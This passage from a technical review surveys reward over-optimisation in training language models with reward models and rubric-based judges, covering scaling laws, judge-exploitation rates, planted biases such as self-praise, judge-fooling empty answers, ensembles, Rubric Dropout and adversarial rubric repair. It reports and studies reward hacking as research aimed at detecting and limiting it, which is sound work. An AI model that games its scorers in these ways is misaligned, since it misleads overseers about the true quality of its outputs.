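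Human raters rated the appeal policy highest for appeal and the personalisation policy highest for personalisation, so training on a score may sometimes have helped, but the margins were too small to mean much. The table has no human ratings of the vector baseline. The precision policy's 4.18 is the lowest of the four, but it could still be an improvement on the model that training started from.

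### Whether the four rewards restrained one another

From these ratings, Jeong and colleagues conclude that a policy should be trained on a diverse set of rewards, because each one keeps the policy from over-optimising the others. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the ratings can't confirm it, because they cover only policies trained on a single reward. They are evidence that single rewards went wrong in places, but they don't show whether the joint reward did better, and the 2023 paper reports no human ratings of P4LM. The abstract of the 2024 conference version, also listed as *Factual and Tailored Recommendation Endorsements Using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, doesn't mention any human evaluation.

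The machine scores offer some indirect support. P4LM scored lower on precision than the precision policy, lower on personalisation than the personalisation policy and lower on appeal than the appeal policy, so the joint reward did keep it from the extremes. But a larger KL penalty or a shorter training run would also have lowered the scores, because a policy that changes less during training has less opportunity to exploit its rewards, however many it has.

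Two results count against the hypothesis, or at least against these four scorers as a test of it. One is that the personalisation and appeal scorers agreed. The appeal scorer gave its highest score to the policy that people found least appealing, which had never trained on appeal. Adding the appeal score to that policy's reward would have encouraged the same kind of text, because the two scorers made the same mistake and so could not correct each other.

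Precision was the reward best placed to restrain the others, since all three policies trained without it scored below the vector baseline on precision. Yet precision was also the score that human raters most clearly disagreed with. P4LM's precision score was most of the way from the vector baseline's to the precision policy's, and its printed pitches contain the same sort of copied plot summary that Jeong and colleagues attribute to the precision reward. If the precision policy earned its high score in a way that raters disliked, P4LM may have earned some of its own score in the same way.

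A direct test would have needed little more than the study already had. Raters could have used the same form for P4LM and the vector baseline, and with errors of about 0.06 on each rating, 200 pairs per model were enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.2. The fairest comparison would also match the policies for how far they had moved from the vector baseline, so that the effect of a cautious training run wasn't mistaken for that of a well-balanced reward. If people had then rated P4LM well above 4.18 for precision and 4.05 for appeal, the lowest ratings that the single-reward policies received, that would have been real evidence for the claim.

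## Over-optimisation: when the score rises and quality does not

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the proxy reward, the score it maximises, after the quality that score stands for has stalled or begun to fall. In the film experiment, human raters ranked the policy trained on precision last for precision, a possible sign of over-optimisation. To measure it, researchers need a reference score that they trust more than the proxy and do not use in training. They track both scores during a run and look for the point where the proxy reward keeps rising but the reference score does not.

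When the proxy is a judge with a rubric, the judge may credit a criterion that the text doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. Suppose a rubric for a pitch of *Frozen* asks for a warning that the story may feel predictable. If the judge accepts "a timeless fairy tale" as that warning, it has made a mistake that a better judge would catch. But if the pitch also falsely claims that the film won five Academy Awards, and no criterion covers awards, even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly won't deduct marks for the claim.

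### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

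They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and then declined. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

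Here $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss (this $\beta$ is not the weight on the KL penalty). Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-$n$ peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement learning peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. The gold score returns to its starting level at $d = 4$, but getting there would mean choosing from about 24 million responses. Reinforcement learning does not have this built-in limit, because each update starts from where the last one ended.

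Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to texts unlike any that the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A text that scores two points above average on the proxy then has an expected true score one point above average, so the noise halves the gain but doesn't turn it into a loss.

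Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons to train them on both led to higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the starting model, but the gold score at that distance was no better. In effect, the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings, but if it holds generally, the penalty limits how far a policy moves from the starting model without improving the gold score at any given distance.

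How far is it safe to travel? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the amount of preference data. In their theory, which they tested with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(K, \ln M)}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the designer allows and $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\ln M$ from 10.3 to 12.6, which lifts the ceiling on the gain by only about 11%. Letting the policy drift further than the data supports brings no further benefit and risks a decline.

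In both studies the gold model defines quality, so neither can measure a decline in anything that model ignores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up captures the mismatch between a proxy and its labels, but not between the labels and what people want.

### Rewards that cover only some of what matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study that other mismatch mathematically. They describe the state of the world by $L$ attributes. A person's utility $U$ increases with every attribute, but so does a cost $C$, which cannot exceed a fixed limit. A machine gradually changes the state to maximise a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

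If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower a missing attribute slightly, put the freed resources into an attribute in the proxy, and raise the proxy further.

Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose these two start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, so utility is 18. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement quality raises utility at first, to 20 when all four attributes are at 5, but then lowers it. The proxy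 peaks at 14.1, up from 6, when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then also 14.1, below its starting value of 18.

The damage stops there because, in this example, pushing an attribute below zero gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result. For any incomplete proxy that increases with each of its attributes, complete optimisation eventually takes utility below any chosen level, however low, if a missing attribute can fall far enough. The result requires $U$ and $C$ to be continuous and to increase strictly with every attribute. The feasible states above any given utility must also form a compact set, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

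A film pitch meets some of these conditions. Its length is limited, so a sentence of praise takes space from a sentence about the film's faults. But early in training a policy can often improve several qualities together, because it isn't yet using its space well. Some qualities that no criterion mentions, such as fluency, may survive because they help a text score well on the criteria that are included. No real training run optimises completely, either. The theorem gives good reason to expect that leaving an attribute out of the proxy will eventually do harm, but it doesn't predict when or how much. In *Moloch's Bargain*, models trained on audience preferences alone misrepresented products more often, which is roughly what one would expect from the theorem. The theorem no longer guarantees harm if the missing attributes stay fixed or if people keep revising the proxy, and some practical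 remedies build on these ideas.

### A weak judge and a strong one

The most detailed rubric-based measurements of over-optimisation come from a May 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. The rewards came from either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs considerably more to run. A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but never supplied a reward.

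Because the panel and the training judge use the same rubric, any gap between their scores comes from how they apply it. A growing gap isn't quite enough to show exploitation, though, since a policy may improve and exploit its judge at the same time. The researchers therefore looked only at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

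$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects those with weights of 3 and 1, the rate is 4/10, or 40%.

| Training judge | Prompts | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
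| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's new credits were for things the panel judged absent. The number of these wrong credits had also risen, so a shortage of real improvements cannot fully explain their growing share. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel but did no better on this measure. Their share of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

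Training with the weak judge still improved the policy. In a separate check of the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and was still 0.36 at step 450. But the training judge's score kept rising long after the panel's had peaked, so anyone watching only the training reward would have seen no reason to stop training.

HealthBench, the medical benchmark with criteria from physicians, showed the same pattern with a different judge, GPT-4.1. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The paper describes this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but the loss calculated from its figures is 19%. Under the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

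The decline can be much steeper. In *Rubric Dropout*, a later study from the same company, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. On the hardest part of HealthBench, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of science questions, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46% within 600 steps.

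### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 wrong credits, then sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. Examples from a *Frozen* rubric show what each kind of error looks like:

- Part of the requirement is missing (36.0%). The criterion asks for both sisters' names and the cause of their separation, and the judge passes a pitch that gives only the names.
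- The judge fills in something unstated (34.6%). The criterion asks the pitch to say that the film suits young children, and the judge infers this from a mention of Disney.
- The match is too loose (29.4%). The criterion asks for a warning about a predictable plot, and the judge passes a remark about the plot in general.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. This suggests that the policies were writing more text that almost met a criterion, which the judges accepted as meeting it, rather than discovering exotic tricks.

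### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten responses. They then computed how probable the policy found each response with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

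Here $y$ is the response, $x$ is the original prompt, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. They call $\Delta$ the self-internalisation gap. Suppose a typical token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it. The gap is $\ln 0.40 - \ln 0.50$, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 48%, the gap shrinks to −0.04, so the policy now writes much the same way with or without the rubric.

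Within each of the four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing or widened again in the middle of training. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint. The point where the gap is smallest is therefore a reasonable place to stop training, and finding it requires no outside grading.

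However, the gap is only as useful as the rubric. It compares the policy with its own attempt to follow the rubric, so a fault the rubric doesn't mention won't affect it much. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, which would have been a reason to continue, even though the answers were getting worse in other ways.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

To look for those other ways, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy from the strong-judge medical run with the model it started from, using the same three frontier models as judges. With the rubric in front of them, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of 500 prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

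| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style, and under 9% went to criteria about errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it might mislead or bore its reader. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria about errors or unwanted content that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 characters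 to 5,778.

The comparison is a little less neutral than "without the rubric" implies. The judges still received a list of qualities, with instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness. They were also told to score an answer that lists many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is sensible, but it describes the trained policy's weakness almost exactly. Padding also lowers two of the ratings, concision and relevance.

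Much of the drop in correctness may come from longer answers having more room for mistakes. The rating scale counted errors, giving a 5 for one or two incorrect claims and a 3 for three or four, regardless of how many claims were correct. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to have more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a larger share of them (−0.01). Whether that makes the answers worse depends on the reader. The number of errors matters to a patient who acts on every claim, even though a measure like the claim-based precision described earlier would change little.

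Even so, a loss of almost three points in concision is hard to explain as a quirk of the prompt, and all three judges gave the trained policy a lower overall rating. Ratings also fell in the other runs. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall ratings fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge reduced the damage considerably, but it couldn't add missing criteria.

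A more balanced rubric seems to help too. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose criteria give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. But they used HealthBench only to test a policy trained on the original rubrics, so the result doesn't show what training on better-balanced ones would do. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair such defects before training begins.

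### Adding a known bias to a judge

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the ordinary judge's score:

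$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 if it doesn't. The features are specific wording ("empower" in one dataset and a "feel free" closing in the other), a rigid three-part format, a warm or blessing tone, and praise of the answer itself. The policy, Qwen3-4B, receives only the total, but the researchers can track the clean score and the bonus separately.

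They took exploitation to start at the first step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers that had the feature had both passed set thresholds. To avoid relying on one choice of thresholds, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common result. The table covers all eight settings, four on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and four on HealthBench. The test score comes from IFBench, another instruction-following benchmark, for the VerInstruct settings and from HealthBench itself for the HealthBench settings.

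| Dataset | Planted bias | Exploitation began | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Not observed | | |
| HealthBench | Tone | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
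| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | Not observed | | |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature is associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before exploitation starts. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one, so a ratio of 1 means no association. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones end with "feel free to ask", the ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9), or 2.25.

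On both datasets, the policy exploited a feature sooner when its ratio was higher. This makes sense because training makes every feature of a good answer more probable, including those unrelated to its quality. Low scores initially hold back a feature found mainly in poor answers. The ratios are close to 1 even for the biases the policy found fastest, so "accompanies good answers" slightly overstates the association, and there were only six runs. On HealthBench, the policy also exploited particular words sooner when the bonus was larger, starting at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

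A policy can't learn that a feature raises the reward if it never writes that feature, so how often it produces the feature must also matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why exploitation never appeared in two settings. Blessings are rare in replies to precise instructions, and a rigid three-part layout is rare in medical advice. Longer training might have changed the result.

A later experiment on mathematics supports this. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model against judges that sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each pattern, they multiplied how often the model produced it at the start by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. By this measure, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time is more dangerous than one that appears in 0.2% and fools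 it 90% of the time. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest product. Ranking patterns by the judge's error rate alone gave the right one in only six. But the researchers had to plant the patterns in the model's earlier training data, because it almost never produced them by itself.

Exploitation in those runs occurred only on hard prompts because GRPO gives a rewarded answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are rewarded. An answer that uses a trick to earn the only reward in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.35 for each rewarded answer when seven of the eight are rewarded.

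Policies in CHERRL usually adopted a bias quickly once they had discovered it. They adopted the format bias more slowly, probably because Qwen3-4B had difficulty producing the three-part layout. Even when told to use it, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Every run with a planted bias ended with lower test scores than the unbiased run, and four of the six ended below the untrained model. Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench before training, and 33.3 and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Self-praise did the most harm on both datasets, although the policy took longest to learn it. Some of this damage does not show up when another model judges the answers. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares answers, the VerInstruct policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, slightly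 above the untrained model's 10.3 and well above the unbiased run's 8.5.

CHERRL also provides known starting dates for exploitation, which can be used to test detectors. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs with the clean score and the bonus removed. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut that the policy may be using, counts how often it appears, and narrows down when it became common. The best version missed the reference date by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where exploitation grew so gradually that the starting date is uncertain. General-purpose coding agents missed by 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors that read isolated samples raised no alarm in three of the six runs, unsurprisingly, since a single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal.

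All six runs contained exploitation, so the main test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Testing the agent on the two settings where no exploitation appeared would have been a natural way to check this.

### What a reference panel can establish

Nearly all the evidence that quality stalled or fell comes from stronger models, not from people. A panel of models can show fairly convincingly that a gain in reward depends on one judge. If GPT-4o mini's score rises while those of three models from different companies do not, the policy has probably learned something specific to GPT-4o mini. Yang and colleagues add that a constant bias in the reference judge can't produce this pattern, because it would move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

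That argument rules out less than it may seem to. Judges are usually biased for or against features of a text, such as length, and training changes those features. A reference judge biased against long answers would give a policy lower scores as its answers grew, even if a reader found them equally good. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could mislead them, so they also examined which criteria the training judge had wrongly passed and how the policy's answers had changed.

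Comparisons with human experts set another limit. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the judges on about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight:

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
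| Whole panel, counting only unanimous rejections as fails | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel members score about as high on similar tasks as the rate at which human graders agree with one another, but so does the strong training judge. These figures therefore give little reason to trust the panel over that judge when they disagree, and some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because they require a unanimous rejection, but that reasoning holds only if the panel seldom rejects something an expert would accept. The rise under the weak judge is better supported, since a fixed rate of panel errors wouldn't by itself produce a 26-point increase.

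The expert verdicts also concerned answers from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained to raise a judge's score. Judges are most likely to fail on over-optimised text, so a panel that does well on ordinary answers may do worse on it. If all three members give high scores to the same empty phrase, a policy can learn to use it without creating a gap between the scores. CHERRL's clean judge has the same weakness. Its scores differed from those of two of the researchers by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close enough to detect a large decline but not a subtle one.

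A panel of models is less useful for judging appeal and personalisation. Medical experts can say whether an answer mentions a drug interaction, so a panel can be tested against them. But only the viewer can confirm that a pitch fits, and three frontier models may agree that it does because they share the same idea of what a personal pitch sounds like.

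## Whether more criteria and more judges prevent over-optimisation

An obvious answer to a scorer that makes mistakes is to add other scorers. Jeong and colleagues took this view when they recommended a diverse set of rewards, each of which would keep the policy from over-optimising the others. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A policy earns undeserved reward by exploiting its scorer's errors.
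2. Different scorers make errors on different texts.
3. A text that pleases all of them is therefore more likely to be good than a text that pleases only one.

The first premise doesn't account for incomplete rubrics. Even a judge that makes no errors can miss faults that its rubric doesn't cover. Adding criteria could help with this, but adding judges that use the same rubric couldn't.

Whether more criteria and judges prevent over-optimisation depends on how the designer combines their scores, since in a weighted sum one very high score can make up for several low ones. When the scores measure different qualities, one score helps limit exploitation of another only if that exploitation would lower it. For example, a precision score doesn't stop a pitch from leaving out bad reviews, because the omission doesn't lower the score.

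### How correlated errors weaken the protection

Suppose each scorer passes a bad pitch 10% of the time. If three scorers err independently, all three pass it only 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that with probability $\rho$ the scorers share whatever flaw decides the verdict and all agree, and that otherwise they err independently. The chance that $n$ scorers all pass the bad pitch is then

$$0.1\,\rho + (1-\rho)\,0.1^n$$

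and $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two scorers' errors.

| Correlation | One scorer | Three scorers | Ten scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 2.08% | 2.00% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5.05% | 5.00% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9.01% | 9.00% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between scorers makes three of them about twenty times as easy to fool as three independent ones. At that correlation, increasing the number of scorers from three to ten hardly helps.

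The problem is worse than the table suggests, because a policy in training doesn't produce bad pitches at random. Three independent scorers would still pass a thousand out of a million bad pitches, and training makes those thousand more likely.

### Averaging several reward models

The most direct use of the argument is an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with five reward models instead of one. The five learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, which set the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the data. A larger reward model provided the reference score. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

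They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose the five models score one pitch 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give a second pitch 2.5. The first pitch wins on the mean, by 3 to 2.5, because of one high score that may be a mistake. The second wins on the lowest score, by 2.5 to 2, and on the mean minus half the variance, by 2.5 to 1.

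With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final reference score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation with this sampling. In reinforcement learning they only reduced it, but adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to remove it, which reduced performance considerably.

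In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google reached a more pessimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed far more about which of a policy's own outputs was best. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different responses from a set of 16 more than half the time.

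That supports the second premise, and the diversity improved the results. In summarisation with the largest reward models, best-of-$n$ outputs beat those of the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that didn't, as scored by a still larger reward model.

But the members of every ensemble also shared some errors, and reinforcement learning amplified them:

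- In helpful dialogue, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were.
- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the source.
- Summaries trained on entailment, the kind of score the film recommender uses for precision, became shorter and dropped numbers.

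Ensembles helped least with entailment. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the classifiers reward the simple strategy of writing less. Their broader explanation is that an ensemble's members give usefully different scores to borderline texts, but can all be wrong in the same direction on texts far from their training data.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be after training on the average reward model. The proof assumes that the models are drawn independently from one distribution, as when a team repeats the training with new seeds. If the average model is correct, the policy does as well as the KL penalty allows, but if the models share a bias, the policy ends up optimised for that bias.

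The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 5 reward models to 20 would halve it. However, the constant of proportionality can be enormous. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL weight of 0.1, its worst-case value in the paper is nearly five billion, so the guarantee is of little use for an ensemble of practical size. The paper includes no experiments on ensembles.

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one, and pretraining each separately takes far more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute needed to run an ensemble by putting three scoring layers on one shared network, although these layers probably share more of their errors than separate models do. Neither kind of ensemble can correct errors that all its members make, or penalise faults in a quality that none of them scores.

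The weak and strong judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study made the same three kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, although prompted judges from different companies should differ more than reward models with different seeds.

### Hiding random criteria

Rubric Dropout is meant to get some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single judge. At each training step, it leaves a random share of a prompt's criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three. The judge still checks the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no calls. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, because otherwise one could score higher just by being assigned easier criteria. The name comes from dropout in neural networks, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

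Suppose pitch A is 4 points ahead of its group's average because of one criterion worth 4 points, and pitch B is 4 points ahead because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both pitches have an expected lead of 2 points. A's lead is either 0 or 4, while B's is usually between 1 and 3.

Before GRPO standardises the rewards, dropout therefore makes the reward for a narrow exploit less reliable but doesn't lower its average relative to that of a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues, who proposed the method, offer this as an intuition about why it works, not as an established mechanism.

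The table compares their dropout runs with the ordinary runs described earlier, which used the same 8-billion-parameter policy, training judge and reference judge. The reference judge costs twenty times as much as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to test prompts whose rubrics were not used in training. The late figures are averages over steps 400 to 600, and "wrongly credited" is the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the reference judge rejected.

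| Test set | Criteria hidden | Best reference score | Late reference score | Wrongly credited, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| | 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| | 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| | 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| | 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't come close to stopping it. On ResearchQA, the reference score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given 67.5%, ten points higher than dropout's late average. If both runs stop at their best checkpoint, dropout leads by only 2.3 points on ResearchQA and 0.3 on HealthBench-Hard, so it is most useful when the peak can't be identified.

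The medical gains may be partly luck. The largest was 3.0 points, for a 4-billion-parameter policy that scored 23.2% without dropout and 26.2% with half the criteria hidden. The researchers ran that setting twice, and the other run scored 23.1%. Nearly all the other results come from single runs. The science gains are more convincing because they appeared at all three model sizes and both dropout rates.

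Hiding 60% of the criteria led to a slightly lower score on HealthBench-Hard than hiding none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses led to an even lower score, 27.0% late in training. That method may concentrate the reward on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

Near-duplicate criteria also weaken dropout. If three criteria repeat the same requirement, hiding each with a probability of 50% removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain comes from one pair of runs in the setting with two runs of each method. In the other pair, ordinary dropout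 scored 1.1 points higher.

Rubric Dropout adds almost no overhead, so it is worth trying. But it only reuses criteria already in the rubric, so the policy is still not penalised for faults that no criterion mentions. A judge that accepts loose matches will also accept them on the remaining criteria.

### Repairing and testing rubrics before training

A different group, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, looks for gaps in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, repeatedly attacks and repairs the rubric for each prompt. For a pitch of *Frozen*, a round might go like this:

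1. An attacker model writes a pitch that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, such as five invented Academy Awards, and describes the fault.
2. A verifier confirms that the pitch passes every criterion. A quality judge that hasn't seen the criteria confirms that the fault is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric, for example by requiring that the description support any award the pitch mentions.
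4. The verifier checks that the faulty pitch no longer passes, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria have survived.

The process ends after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row bring no accepted change.

On nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the first drafts and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing out a faulty response. The average rubric on JudgeBench grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so the gain came more from better criteria than from additional ones.

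The researchers also trained three policies with rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 76.5 on BiGGen Bench before training, 77.3 after training with the first-draft rubrics, 78.0 with the best rival's rubrics and 78.7 with RubricArmor's repaired rubrics. The study didn't track both a training score and a reference score during training, so its evidence that the rubrics improved is stronger than its evidence that over-optimisation came later or did less harm.

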